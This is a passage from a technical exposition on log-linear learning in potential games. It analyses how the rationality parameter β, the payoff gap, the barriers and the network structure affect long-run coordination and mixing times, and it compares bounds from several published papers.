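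If each of the N separate terms lies between 0 and 1, their sum can be as large as N, so every payoff must be divided by N to keep the sum between 0 and 1. This shrinks the gap by a factor of N, and β must grow by the same factor to leave behaviour unchanged. With ten players, the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the required β rises from 64 to 640. The value from the general formula rises from 169 to 1,686, so the structure lowers the required β by the same factor whether or not the payoffs are rescaled.

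Differences in how payoffs are scaled explain much of the difference between published results on how β grows with N. Shah and Shin's conclusion that β must grow at least in proportion to N under ordinary revision holds for a potential between 0 and 1. In the example with 100 players, the gain from choosing action 1 was 1/N, which shrinks as the population grows. If that gain were 1 for every player, a β of 3 would keep about 95% of the players on action 1 at any population size.

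Maddux and colleagues assume that both the payoffs and the potential lie between 0 and 1. In a large game, the payoffs can meet this assumption when the potential does not. For example, if each of N players gains up to 1 from a better action, whatever the others do, the potential ranges from 0 to N. Applying their theorem to such a game requires first dividing the payoffs, the gap and the target ε by N. Two papers can be compared quickly by multiplying β by the payoff difference that one player faces when revising its action.

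### Stag hunts on networks

The network stag hunts of Wang and colleagues show the effects of both the logarithm of N and the choice of units. Each agent plays with all K neighbours at once, uses the same action with all of them, and adds up the payoffs. As before, we assume the task difficulty θ is below 1/2, so that full participation is the maximiser.

Their bound on the smallest β, from the previous section, is an instance of the formula above, with two actions per agent and a cost of at least d = K(1/2 − θ) for each absent agent:

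β ≈ log(N/δ) / (K(1/2 − θ)).

For 14 agents, θ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the required value falls from 7.0 at K = 4 to 2.2 at K = 13, where every agent is linked to every other.

This is only an upper limit on the smallest sufficient β, but the counting condition supplies a lower one. Any one of the N agents can drop out of full participation, which lowers the potential by K(1 − θ). Hence

β ≥ log(N(1 − δ)/δ) / (K(1 − θ)).

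Both bounds fall as 1/K and rise with log N, and at θ = 0.3 they differ by a factor of about 3.5. The exact required value is close to the lower bound, at about 2.0 for K = 4 and 0.62 for K = 13.

The benefit of extra neighbours depends on agents summing their payoffs. Averaging over neighbours would divide every payoff by K, so β would have to be K times larger. The two requirements would then be 2.0 × 4 and 0.62 × 13, both about 8. Well-connected agents can thus manage with a smaller β because more is at stake in each decision. Adding links without raising these stakes should not be expected to reduce the required β as much.

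With summed payoffs, Wang and colleagues prove that adding a link to any connected network, including one where some agents have more neighbours than others, strictly raises the probability of full coordination at every positive β. For θ below 1/2, a new link adds 1 − 2θ to the potential if both of its agents take part, subtracts θ if only one does, and adds nothing if neither does. Full participation always gets the largest increase, so it becomes more likely relative to the other joint actions. A designer who cannot raise β can add links instead.

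If the number of links is fixed, the evidence favours spreading them evenly, so that every agent has the same number of neighbours. The strength of the proof varies with β and N:

- **Small β.** Wang and colleagues expand the sum in the Gibbs formula for β near zero. To second order, the network matters only through the sum of the squared numbers of neighbours, which is smallest when the links are evenly spread.
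- **Moderate β.** They prove only that an even network maximises a lower bound on the probability of coordination. Whether it maximises the probability itself is an open question.
- **Many agents.** Their theorem covers every positive β in large networks without dominant hubs. The proof treats the potential of a randomly drawn joint action as normally distributed. That approximation is good for typical joint actions, but at a fixed β the Gibbs sum depends mostly on rare ones with unusually high potential. The argument is therefore secure only if β shrinks as the network grows.

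For large β, the counting argument leads to the same conclusion. When an agent with k neighbours drops out, the potential falls by k(1 − θ), so the agents with the fewest neighbours are the most likely to drop out. The combined weight of all single departures is smallest when all agents have the same number of neighbours.

Simulations show the same pattern. Among networks of 14 agents and 42 links, Wang and colleagues found that coordination was most likely when every agent had six neighbours. *On the role of network structure in learning to coordinate with bounded rationality* (Zhang and Vasconcelos, 2024) reports that an even network of 20 agents and 100 links did better than all 100 random networks it was compared with.

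### All of the players or most of them

So far, a single wrong player has counted as a miss. This standard is severe in a large population and causes most of the growth in the required β. With separate terms again, four actions and d = 0.1, β = 60 keeps each player on the best action 99.3% of the time, regardless of N. The probability that all players are on it at once is 93% with ten players, 48% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

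β must therefore grow with log N to keep every player at the optimum, but a fixed β is enough to keep a given share of them there. In this example, β = 40 keeps an average of 95% of the players on their best actions for any N.

The same holds whenever each wrong player costs at least d. By the entropy bound, the average loss of potential is at most (N log A)/β. If each wrong player accounts for at least d of this loss, the average share of wrong players is at most

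log A / (βd),

which does not depend on N. The bound is cautious. It asks for a β of 277 to keep 95% of players right in the example where 40 is enough. It also says nothing useful about the lock, where a wrong player may add nothing to the loss, and where β must grow linearly with N to open the lock at all.

The appropriate standard depends on the task. Robots lifting a load together may need every robot to take part, while a traffic planner can tolerate a few drivers on the wrong road. In stag hunts where each agent has four neighbours and θ = 0.3, a β of 2.0 is just enough for 14 agents to achieve full participation in 95% of rounds. With 1,000 agents at the same β, full participation occurs in only about 2% of rounds, but on average only four agents are missing. These are long-run figures and don't show how quickly a large population reaches such a state.

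## How long does learning take to settle at a given value?

The nine-million-round stay at (B,B) in the two-by-two game at β = 20 follows from a formula that works for any β. In each round at (B,B), the revising player switches to A with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp(0.8β)),

so on average 1 + exp(0.8β) rounds pass before it happens. The players are then mismatched, and the outcome depends mostly on who revises next. If it is the player still on B, that player almost certainly joins the other at A. If it is the player who has just switched, that player almost certainly goes back. About half of the attempts fail, so the expected time from (B,B) to (A,A) is roughly

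2(1 + exp(0.8β)) rounds.

The mixing time grows at the same rate. *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) derives it for all two-player coordination games with two actions. Let p = 1/(1 + exp(β)) be the probability that a revising player abandons (A,A), and let q be the corresponding probability for (B,B). Each round, the distance between the distribution of play and the stationary distribution shrinks by the factor 1 − (p + q)/2. From (B,B), the worst start, the distance after t rounds is the long-run probability of (A,A) times (1 − (p + q)/2)^(t − 1). The mixing time is the first t at which this distance is 1/4 or less.

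| β | Long-run probability of (A,A) | Expected rounds from (B,B) to (A,A) | Mixing time in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 113 | 87 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 6,000 | 6,600 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 18 million | 24 million |

Each extra unit of β multiplies the expected wait by about 2.2, so a cautiously high β can make learning take much longer. A 95% share of rounds at (A,A) requires a β of at least 14.7, where the expected wait is about 260,000 rounds. The gap bound gives a β of 22, which raises the expected wait to about 82 million rounds.

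### The barrier

The 0.8 in the exponent is the drop in potential that the players must accept on their way from (B,B) to (A,A). The barrier D generalizes this number. A path from joint action a to joint action b changes one player's action at a time, and its depth is Φ(a) minus the lowest potential along it. For each pair where b has at least as high a potential as a, we find the smallest depth of any path from a to b. D is the largest of these values over all such pairs, so it measures the worst trap in the game. The drop of 1 on the way out of (A,A) does not count, because no other joint action has a potential as high.

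Auletta and colleagues prove in their paper on convergence that D determines the mixing time when β is large. In a fixed game with D above zero, the mixing time is exp(βD) apart from factors that matter less and less as β grows. (The paper writes ζ for D, and its formula for the Gibbs distribution lacks the minus sign that its reversed potential needs.)

The lower bound uses a bottleneck argument. Suppose play starts inside a set of joint actions whose long-run probability is at most 1/2, with starting probabilities proportional to the stationary ones. Let B be the probability that play leaves the set in one round. After t rounds, the probability that play has left is at most tB. The stationary distribution puts probability at least 1/2 outside the set, so the distance from it is still at least 1/2 − tB. Reducing the distance to 1/4 therefore takes at least 1/(4B) rounds. In the two-by-two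 game, the set containing only (B,B) has B = q, which gives a minimum of 745 rounds at β = 10. The true time is 6,600 rounds, but both grow like exp(0.8β). In a general game, the set consists of everything that play can reach from the bottom of the worst trap without dropping by D, and its B is at most a constant times exp(−βD).

To get an upper bound, the paper connects every pair of joint actions by a path with the smallest possible depth and adds up the traffic these paths put on each single move. Mixing is slow only if some move carries too much traffic. This gives a bound on the relaxation time, which is roughly the number of rounds it takes for the slowest-fading effect of the starting point to shrink by a factor of e (2/(p + q) in the two-by-two game). With N players and A actions each, the relaxation time is at most N A^(2N+1) exp(βD). The factor before the exponential is about 21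 million for ten players with two actions each, so the bound is informative only when β is large.

The barrier and the gap Δ are separate features of a game, and together they decide how expensive accuracy is. Putting the gap bound's β = log(M/δ)/Δ into exp(βD) gives

(M/δ)^(D/Δ).

In the two-by-two game, D/Δ is 4, and with δ = 0.05 the expression is 80⁴, or 41 million. Doubling this to account for failed attempts gives the 82 million rounds above. Halving the gap squares the expression. If the barrier is lower than the gap, the wait grows more slowly than M.

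### Bounds for every β and for small β

The barrier result says little about a moderate β. For that, Auletta and colleagues have a bound that holds at every value. Write R for the difference between the highest and lowest potential. The mixing time is at most

2AN exp(βR) × (log 4 + βR + N log A).

The proof starts with β = 0, where players choose at random and each revision makes one player's action independent of their past actions. At β = 0, the relaxation time is at most N. The proof then compares play at β with play at zero. Some moves between two poor actions become very rare at high β, but the player can still get from one to the other in two steps, through the best available action. With these two-step routes taken into account, the relaxation time grows by a factor of at most 2A exp(βR). The last bracket in the formula converts relaxation time into mixing time.

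In the two-by-two game at β = 10, this gives 2.3 million rounds instead of 6,600, partly because R is 1 while D is only 0.8. But the exponent cannot be improved without more information about the game. The paper constructs games in which the barrier equals the whole range, even though no single move changes the potential by much. For example, suppose ten players choose between two actions, and the potential is 1 when they all agree and falls by 0.2 for each player in the minority. Moving from one consensus to the other requires passing through a five–five split, where the potential is zero. At β = 20, a revising player breaks a consensus about 2% of the time, so single mistakes are common. But the bottleneck argument gives a mixing time of at least 960,000 rounds, because five players have to switch before the first ones switch back.

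Learning is always fast if β is small enough. Let s be the largest change in potential that one player can cause by switching. If β is at most c/(Ns) for some constant c below 1, the mixing time is at most N log(4N)/(1 − c), which is of order N log N, about as long as it takes for every player to get a turn. Auletta and colleagues prove this by running two copies of the game from different starting points with the same random draws. Suppose the copies differ only in what player j does. With probability 1/N, j moves next, faces the same situation in both copies and makes the same choice, so the copies merge. If another player moves, that player may choose differently in the two copies and create a second difference, but the probability of this is at most βs ≤ c/N. On average, differences therefore disappear faster than they spread, which gives the bound.

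With 100 players and s = 1, β = 0.005 gives a bound of about 1,200 rounds, or 12 turns each. But at this β, a player who can gain 1 from the better action chooses it with probability only 0.501, so settling this fast is of little use. The condition on β is strict because it allows for all N − 1 other players reacting to j. If only K players react to j, the same argument works with K in place of N, and β can be as large as c/(Ks) however many players there are.

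### When a high β costs little

In some games, learning time stays bounded however large β becomes. The simplest case is a game where the payoff differences between a player's actions do not depend on what the others do. Once every player has revised, play no longer depends on its starting point. This takes at most about N log(4N) rounds at any β. Three rounds are enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier. For ten players whose potential is a sum of separate terms, 37 rounds are enough, so the β of 64 that such a game may need does not add to the learning time.

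Auletta and colleagues extend this to every game with dominant strategies, whether or not it has a potential. A dominant strategy is an action that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other players do. A revising player picks it with probability at least 1/A at every β, because no action has a larger weight in the softmax. As before, two copies of the game run until every player has revised. With probability at least 1/A^N, all players have then made their dominant choice in both copies, so the copies coincide. Repeating this until it succeeds takes a number of rounds of order A^N × N log N, which does not depend on β.

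This bound can still be enormous, and the combination lock from earlier shows that it has to be. Choosing the right position is a dominant strategy there because it never lowers a player's payoff. But a player whose partners have the wrong combination gains nothing from it and turns the dial at random. The paper uses this game to prove a lower bound of (A^N − 1)/(4(A − 1)) once β is large enough for the right combination to have a long-run probability of at least 1/2. With ten dials of four positions, that is about 87,000 rounds. The lock has no barrier (D = 0), but learning is slow because the players have to find one joint action among about a million without any hints.

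A small β does not help the players. The group's 2010 paper studies the lock, under the name "OR game", with two positions per dial and a payoff difference of 1. If β is below log N by a constant factor, play mixes in order N log N rounds, but the players hardly ever have the right combination. They need a β of about 0.69N to have it half of the time. For 20 players, that is 13.9, while log N is 3.0, and the mixing time is at least 262,000 rounds.

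Having several equilibria does not alone make learning slow. The 2010 paper also includes a three-player congestion game in which each player's cost is 2 at one equilibrium and 5 at the other. A player at the bad equilibrium loses nothing by switching alone, and after one switch the others gain by following. A revising player chooses the good action at least half of the time at any β, and 150 rounds are enough for mixing even if players almost never make mistakes that raise their cost. Learning is slow only when there is a trap that players must accept a loss to leave. Auletta and colleagues suggest that the potential games whose mixing time stays bounded as β grows may be exactly those with D = 0, but they leave the question open.

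Games without a potential can also settle quickly. In matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to switch and play never gets stuck. When all players revise at once, games still divide into those where the settling time grows exponentially with β and those where it stays bounded, according to *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local-Interaction Games* (2012).

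### The shape of the network

Suppose players on a network play the two-by-two game with all their neighbours, under the same rules as in the stag hunts of Wang and colleagues. Each link is worth 1 if both players choose A and 0.8 if both choose B, and the potential is the sum over the links. Everyone would be better off if they all played A, and the question is how hard it is to get there when they all start at B.

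On a ring, the first player to switch to A breaks two links worth 0.8 each, so the potential drops by 1.6. Each neighbour who then follows loses one link worth 0.8 and gains one worth 1, which raises the potential by 0.2. D is therefore 1.6 on a ring of any size. In a clique, where all players are linked to each other, the potential keeps falling until nearly half of them have switched.

| Players | Ring, payoffs summed | Clique, payoffs summed | Ring, payoffs averaged | Clique, payoffs averaged |
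|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 18 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1,782 | 0.8 | 18 |

The last two columns divide each player's payoff by the number of neighbours, so that players in the clique do not have larger payoffs just because they have more neighbours. The barrier in the clique still grows in proportion to the number of players.

Auletta and colleagues generalise this with the cutwidth of a network. Line the players up in some order and count the links that cross each gap between neighbours in the line. The cutwidth χ is the largest of these counts in the order that makes it smallest. It is 2 for a ring and 25 for a clique of ten. If players switch one by one in this order, the only mismatched links at any moment are those that cross the gap between the players who have switched and those who have not. The mixing time for the game above is therefore at most

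2N³ exp(1.8χβ) × (Nβ + 1),

where 1.8 is the sum of the two link values. For a ring of 100 players the exponent is 3.6β, whereas the bound based on the range of the potential has 100β. In a clique the cutwidth bound is poor. With ten players its exponent is 45β, and the barrier is only 18.

For a ring where both actions are equally good and each matched link is worth v, the paper bounds the mixing time more sharply, at no less than order exp(2vβ) and no more than order exp(2vβ) × N log N. The proof again uses the two copies. A difference between them can spread only to the two adjacent players, and at any finite β it is slightly more likely to disappear than to spread. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, similarly find that the risk-dominant action spreads slowly in highly connected networks and quickly in sparse networks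 with local links.

A clique (a fully connected network) can still settle quickly, because it also requires a smaller β. In the stag hunt of Wang and colleagues with 14 agents and θ = 0.3, a clique achieves full participation in 95% of rounds at β = 0.62. To get from no participation to full participation, the group must pass through a state with four participants, where the potential is 9.6 lower than at the start. But there are 1,001 ways to choose those four, which at this β outweighs the drop, so the expected time is only about 110 rounds, or eight turns per agent. At β = 2.0, the value required for the same agents with four neighbours each, the clique would take about 2.2 million rounds. Adding links without lowering β can therefore make a group much slower, even though it raises the long-run probability of coordination.

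In a large clique, the change from fast to slow learning is sharp. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2012) discusses the case where each pair of players earns 1 for matching and −1 for not matching. The mixing time is polynomial in N if β is below 1/N, and grows faster than any polynomial if β is above c/N for a constant c larger than 1. To see why, suppose the share of players on the first action exceeds the share on the second by x. A revising player's probability of choosing the first action then exceeds the probability of choosing the second by tanh(βNx), which is about βNx for small x. Below the threshold this is smaller than x, so majorities shrink. Above it, a small majority attracts more players than it loses and can last for a very long time.

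### What happens before play settles

When mixing takes millions of rounds, the stationary distribution does not predict play in the first few thousand. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, describe this period using metastable distributions. A distribution is metastable for T rounds, with error ε, if play that starts from it stays within distance ε of it throughout. They also define a pseudo-mixing time, the time play takes to get close to such a distribution from a given start.

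In the two-by-two game, staying at (B,B) is metastable with error ε for about ε exp(0.8β) rounds. At β = 20, players who start at (B,B) have at least a 99% chance of being there in each of the first 89,000 rounds. If they start mismatched, whoever revises first almost certainly adopts the other's action, so the players end up at (A,A) or (B,B) with equal probability and then stay for millions of rounds. The probability of (A,A) therefore stays at about 50% for a very long time, although it is 98% in the stationary distribution. The paper says that play from a mismatch quickly comes close to the stationary distribution, which is right only if the two equilibria have the same potential. The paper's theorem still holds, because a mixture of two metastable distributions is itself metastable.

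On a ring, when β is large compared with log N, the outcome depends on the starting point. Two adjacent players on the better action almost always convert the whole ring, in order N² rounds, because each supports the other while their neighbours gain by joining them. A single isolated adopter succeeds about two times out of three, because it gives up only if its own turn comes before that of either neighbour, and both neighbours would follow it. With d isolated adopters, the probability of failure is at most about 1/(2^d + 1), or 3% for five of them. If the two actions are equally good, the probability that one of them takes over is close to its initial share of players, wherever on the ring those players are. In every case, the ring then stays in agreement for longer than any polynomial in N.

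Play can spend a long time away from the peaks of the potential. In a game where players earn 1 if all of them choose the same action and 0 otherwise, a group that starts out divided wanders at random. Every divided joint action has a potential of 0, and play leaves each one quickly, but the group reaches agreement only about once in 2^(N−1) rounds, or about once in 524,000 rounds for 20 players. Raising β hardly changes this rate.

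Ferraioli and Ventre asked whether potential games in general settle quickly into a long-lasting pattern from every starting point. They had to exclude games whose traps change erratically as players are added, because no systematic result can hold for them. In the remaining games, which they call asymptotically well-behaved, every starting point has a metastable distribution that lasts longer than any polynomial in N. Play reaches it in polynomial time as long as β is not too large relative to the inverse of the biggest one-step change in potential. This condition is needed because players with a very high β almost always make a best response, and in some potential games a sequence of best responses can take more than polynomially many steps to reach any equilibrium.

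## Which value does best in a limited number of rounds?

A larger β raises the share of rounds that play eventually spends at the best joint action, but play takes longer to get there. If the players have only T rounds, the best β is a compromise. The two-by-two game shows how it works out. For players who start at (B,B), the probability of being at (A,A) after T rounds is

μ(A,A) × [1 − (1 − (p + q)/2)^(T − 1)],

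where μ(A,A) is the long-run probability of (A,A), and p and q are, as before, the probabilities that a revising player abandons (A,A) and (B,B). The factor μ(A,A) rises with β. The bracket falls, because players with a high β rarely leave (B,B). For 1,000 rounds the formula gives these values.

| β | Long-run probability of (A,A) | Probability of (A,A) after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
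| 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.15 |

The best β is about 6.2. Setting β too low by 2 reduces the probability of (A,A) by 0.08, while setting it too high by 2 reduces it by 0.29. This is because the long-run probability improves slowly with β, as the gap Δ is only 0.2, while the time needed to leave (B,B) grows like exp(0.8β). At the best β, players miss (A,A) with probability 0.235. Almost all of this is long-run error, and less than 0.01 of it comes from groups that have not yet had time to settle.

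A longer budget allows a larger β.

| Rounds | Best β | Probability of (A,A) at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 | 0.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.2 | 0.94 |

These values are for players who start in the trap and care only about where they end up. If they choose their first actions at random, about half of the groups reach (A,A) almost at once. The best β for 1,000 rounds is then 6.6, and setting β too high does less harm. At β = 10, the probability of (A,A) is 0.57, compared with 0.15 when players start in the trap. Players who start at (B,B) but care about every round should use a smaller β so that they leave sooner. They play (A,A) in 67% of the 1,000 rounds at β = 4.9, compared with 60% at β = 6.2.

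### A formula for the best value

In a general game, two things can go wrong after T rounds. Play may have settled but be at an inferior joint action, which has a probability of at most M exp(−βΔ). Or it may still be in the trap where it started. The average time to leave the worst trap is about C exp(βD), where D is the barrier and C is a constant that depends on the game (2 in the two-by-two game). Settling within T rounds requires exp(βD) to be smaller than T, so if we ignore everything that grows more slowly, the best choice is

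β ≈ (log T)/D,

and the resulting miss probability is about M T^(−Δ/D). To bring it down to η, the players need about (M/η)^(D/Δ) rounds.

The ratio D/Δ determines how much extra rounds help. In the two-by-two game the ratio is 4, so halving the miss probability takes about 16 times as many rounds. In a game with a barrier of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the ratio is 10, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many.

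For realistic budgets, (log T)/D is too large. With 1,000 rounds it gives β = 8.6 in the two-by-two game, where the probability of (A,A) is only 0.38. The problem is that the average escape time is then about twice the budget. A better formula comes from treating the escape as an event with the same small chance in every round. Let x be the number of average escape times that fit into the budget, x = T/(C exp(βD)). The probability of still being trapped is then about exp(−x). Setting the derivative of the total error to zero gives

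D x exp(−x) = Δ × (long-run miss probability).

In the two-by-two game, x lies between 3 and 6 for all the budgets in the table. A simple rule is to choose β so that the budget is five times the average escape time:

β = log(T/(5C))/D.

This gives 5.8 for 1,000 rounds, 8.6 for 10,000 and 14.4 for a million, all close to the best values.

The rule requires the barrier D, which a designer often does not know. The range of the potential is a safe substitute because D can never exceed it, but using it can make β much lower than necessary. Take two players with ten actions each and a potential between 0 and 1. The general mixing-time bound of Auletta and colleagues, which uses only the range, guarantees that play settles within a million rounds if β is at most about 7.5. In many such games the real barrier is far lower. In the random games that Maddux and colleagues simulate, for example, the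 best joint action can have a payoff 0.1 above the runner-up's, and 18 paths of two or three moves lead from the runner-up to the best. In half of these games, the payoff along at least one of these paths never falls more than 0.135 below the runner-up's. With a barrier of 0.135, exp(βD) is still only about 20,000 at β = 73. Knowing the barrier therefore raises the usable β about tenfold.

Time can also be short because the game keeps changing. Shah and Shin analyse their modified revision rule in a population of interchangeable players that people join and leave. Each arrival or departure moves the distribution of play away from its long-run form by an amount of order 1/N, where N is the number of players, and learning moves it back a little before the next change. They prove that the expected shortfall stays below ε if successive changes are at least a time of order exp(4β)/ε² apart. This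 gap does not depend on N, because both effects shrink as 1/N, but it grows about 55-fold with each unit increase in β.

### The theorem of Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour

Maddux and colleagues turn the trade-off into a guarantee for every potential game with a potential between 0 and 1 and at least four actions per player. If M_{ε/2} of the M joint actions lie within ε/2 of the top, their Theorem 3 prescribes

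β ≥ log((M − M_{ε/2})(4/ε − 1)/M_{ε/2}) / max(ε/2, Δ)

and guarantees an expected shortfall of at most ε, from any starting point, after

t ≥ (25N²A⁵/(16π²)) × exp(4β) × (log log M + log β + 2 log(4/ε)) rounds.

Since the potential lies between 0 and 1, its expected value after t rounds is at least its long-run average minus twice the distance between the distribution of play and the Gibbs distribution. By the paper's Lemma 4, the prescribed β keeps the long-run shortfall to at most ε/2. That lemma fails in some games with a very small gap, but the entropy bound repairs it. The rest of the proof finds how many rounds bring the distance down to ε/4.

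For this, the paper follows the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the Gibbs distribution. Each round reduces it by at least a fixed fraction ρ, called the log-Sobolev constant. At the start, the divergence is at most log(1/μ_min), where μ_min is the long-run probability of the least likely joint action. The number of rounds needed is therefore about

(1/ρ) × (log log(1/μ_min) + 2 log(4/ε)).

The more common argument, based on the relaxation time, gives a bound with log(1/μ_min) in place of log log(1/μ_min). Since log(1/μ_min) can be as large as β + N log A, the bound here can be considerably smaller if ρ is not much worse than the rate it replaces.

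The remaining step is a lower bound on ρ, which produces the factor exp(4β). The paper starts with N walkers who each move at random around a circle of A positions, a process whose constant is known. It compares this process with log-linear learning at β = 0, and then compares learning at β = 0 with learning at the actual β. A comparison becomes weaker if some joint actions or moves are very rare. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the least likely joint action has a long-run probability of at least exp(−β)/A^N, and a revising player picks any given action with probability at least exp(−β)/A. The final bound on ρ contains the joint-action probability once and the choice probability three times, which gives four factors of exp(−β).

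Two of the four are avoidable. They appear because the divergence argument needs the constant for two consecutive rounds, and the paper derives it from the constant for one round with a crude estimate. In a potential game, the estimate is unnecessary. A revision redraws one player's action from its long-run distribution given what the others are doing. Such a redraw is a projection, and an average of projections has no negative eigenvalues, so two rounds always bring play at least as close to the Gibbs distribution as one. The constant for two rounds is therefore at least as large as the constant for one, and the bound becomes

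(25NA³/(16π²)) × exp(2β) × (log log M + log β + 2 log(4/ε)).

### Earlier results for special classes of games

Maddux and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier bounds for narrower classes of games. Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi's 2009 bound covers routing games in which the delay on each road is a polynomial in the number of users. Shah and Shin's main theorem covers games with interchangeable players and assumes a smooth potential, where the constant λ again limits changes in the potential. Borowski and Marden extended this theorem to several groups of interchangeable players.

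| Result | Games | Growth with N | Growth with 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asadpour and Saberi | Routing games with polynomial delays | Polynomial | Exponential |
| Shah and Shin | Interchangeable players, smooth potential, modified revision | About N² | Exponential |
| Borowski and Marden | Groups of interchangeable players, smooth potential, modified revision | About N² | Exponential |
| Maddux and colleagues, Corollary 15 | Interchangeable players, modified revision | Polynomial, degree about 3A/Δ | Polynomial, degree about 3/Δ, for small ε |
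| Maddux and colleagues, Theorem 3 | All potential games | Exponential | Polynomial, degree 4/Δ, for small ε |

Two entries differ from the published summaries. Maddux and colleagues list the bound for routing games as exponential in N in their table, but their text correctly describes it as polynomial in N. Shah and Shin describe their learning time as almost linear in N, but they measure time in units that each contain about N revisions. In rounds with one revision each, the bound grows like N² log log N.

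These times grow slowly with N but can still be very long. At the β of 692 calculated earlier for four actions, the learning time in Shah and Shin's theorem contains a factor of exp(3β), or about 10^900. In the extension to several groups, the bound also grows exponentially with the number of groups and actions.

Small examples need a much smaller β than Borowski and Marden's theorem gives. They calculated exact learning times for the earlier game with two groups of seven players, adding a third group that has only one action and contributes nothing to welfare. For each rule, they used the β it needs to reach 98% of the maximum welfare in the long run. With welfare scaled so that its maximum is 1, their own rule needs a β of about 45, while their theorem gives more than 1,000.

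With one idle player in the third group, ordinary log-linear learning took about 9,400 revisions to come close to its long-run welfare, and Borowski and Marden's rule took 743. With 500 idle players, their rule still took 743, but the ordinary rule took about 323,000 because it gives most turns to players who cannot change anything. The best β is the same in both cases, so learning time depends on who gets to revise as well as on β. In a second test, which assigned sensors to targets, the ordinary rule was faster with few weak sensors and slower with more.

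### What "polynomial in 1/ε" means

Maddux and colleagues present the polynomial dependence on 1/ε as the main advance over the earlier bounds. The claim is correct for a fixed game and a small ε, but the polynomial can have a very high degree. If ε/2 is below the gap and there is one maximiser, exp(4β) is roughly

(4M/ε)^(4/Δ).

With Δ = 0.1 the exponent is 40, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 10^12. The paper's shorter statement of the theorem has an exponent of 1/max(ε, Δ), without the 4. The notation in that statement allows logarithmic factors to be left out, but not a constant in an exponent.

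When ε/2 is larger than the gap, the exponent becomes 8/ε, so the bound is exponential in 1/ε, like the earlier ones. This condition usually holds in a large population with a smooth potential, where the gap shrinks as players are added. The earlier bounds do not depend on the gap, so they hold even when it is tiny.

For two players with ten actions each, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the theorem gives β = 90. The table compares how many rounds each method allows for learning at that β.

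| Method | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Theorem 3 | 5 × 10^161 |
| Theorem 3 with exp(2β) instead of exp(4β) | 3 × 10^81 |
| General mixing-time bound of Auletta and colleagues | 3 × 10^42 |
| exp(βD) with a barrier of 0.135 | 2 × 10^5 |

The bound of Auletta and colleagues is more than a decade older than Theorem 3 and also covers every potential game. Combined with the gap bound on the long-run shortfall, it gives a finite-time guarantee with an exponent of about 1/Δ. This bound is smaller than Theorem 3's because it contains exp(β) only once, but it is still useless as a forecast in this case. The last row omits constant factors and applies only to games with a barrier that low, but it shows that most of the difference comes from assuming the worst possible barrier.

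### How much of the exponent is unavoidable

Maddux and colleagues leave lower bounds on the learning time to future work. A variant of the two-by-two game provides one. Let the common payoff be 1 at (A,A), 1 − Δ at (B,B) and 0 otherwise, and let play start at (B,B). The formula at the start of this section still applies, with q = 1/(1 + exp(β(1 − Δ))). For the miss probability to be at most δ after T rounds, two conditions must hold:

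- The long-run probability of (A,A) must be at least 1 − δ, because from this start the probability never exceeds its long-run value. This requires exp(βΔ) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.
- Play must have had time to leave (B,B). Since the chance of leaving in any round is at most exp(−β(1 − Δ)), this requires T ≥ (1 − δ) exp(β(1 − Δ)).

Together they give

T ≥ (1 − δ) × ((1 − δ)/δ)^((1 − Δ)/Δ),

whatever value of β the players use, as long as they keep it fixed. With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 billion rounds, in a game with just two players and two actions. The barrier here is 1 − Δ, so the exponent is D/Δ again.

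A degree of about 1/Δ is therefore unavoidable for a fixed β in the worst case. The exponent from Auletta and colleagues is close to this limit, while the exponent of 4/Δ in Theorem 3 is about four times as large as the limit. However, the lower bound assumes a high barrier, so it does not cover games in which the players can reach the best joint action without a large loss.

### What the simulations show

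Maddux and colleagues tested their prescription on the random ten-by-ten games described above, averaging over ten games in each setting. With ε fixed at 0.05, lowering the gap from 0.15 to 0.10 and then 0.075 raised the time to reach the target more than proportionally. With the gap fixed at 0.1, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.02 also raised the time. In every setting, learning reached the target in a time short enough to simulate and far below the theorem's bound.

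The paper concludes that the gap is an important measure of how long learning takes. The experiments support this only in part, because β changed along with the gap. The formula gives a β of 60 for the gap of 0.15, 90 for 0.10 and 120 for 0.075, and a higher β slows learning even if the game stays the same.

A smaller gap makes the target easier to meet. If players divide their time between the best joint action and the runner-up, a shortfall of 0.05 requires them to spend two thirds of their rounds at the best one when the gap is 0.15, but only one third when it is 0.075. Much of the slowdown may therefore come from the formula for β. In the evenly spread version of the game with a gap of 0.1, a β of 23 is enough for a long-run shortfall of 0.05. With a barrier D of 0.135, exp(βD) is about 22 at β = 23 and about 180,000 at β = 90. The simulations used only the prescribed β, so they did not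 test whether a smaller one reaches the target sooner.

The second experiment varies β much less, from 83 to 99, because ε appears only inside the logarithm. Its easiest target, a shortfall of 0.1, is a weak test because players who are stuck at the runner-up forever still meet it.

### Why the time can grow exponentially with the number of players

The bound in Theorem 3 contains A^N to a high power, so it grows exponentially with the number of players. Maddux and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable in general, because finding a joint action within ε of the highest potential is NP-complete. For example, each player in a network might pick one of two sides and earn 1 for every neighbour on the other side. The potential is then the number of links between the two sides, and maximising it is the Max-Cut problem. Solving Max-Cut is NP-hard, and so is getting within a few percent of the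 maximum.

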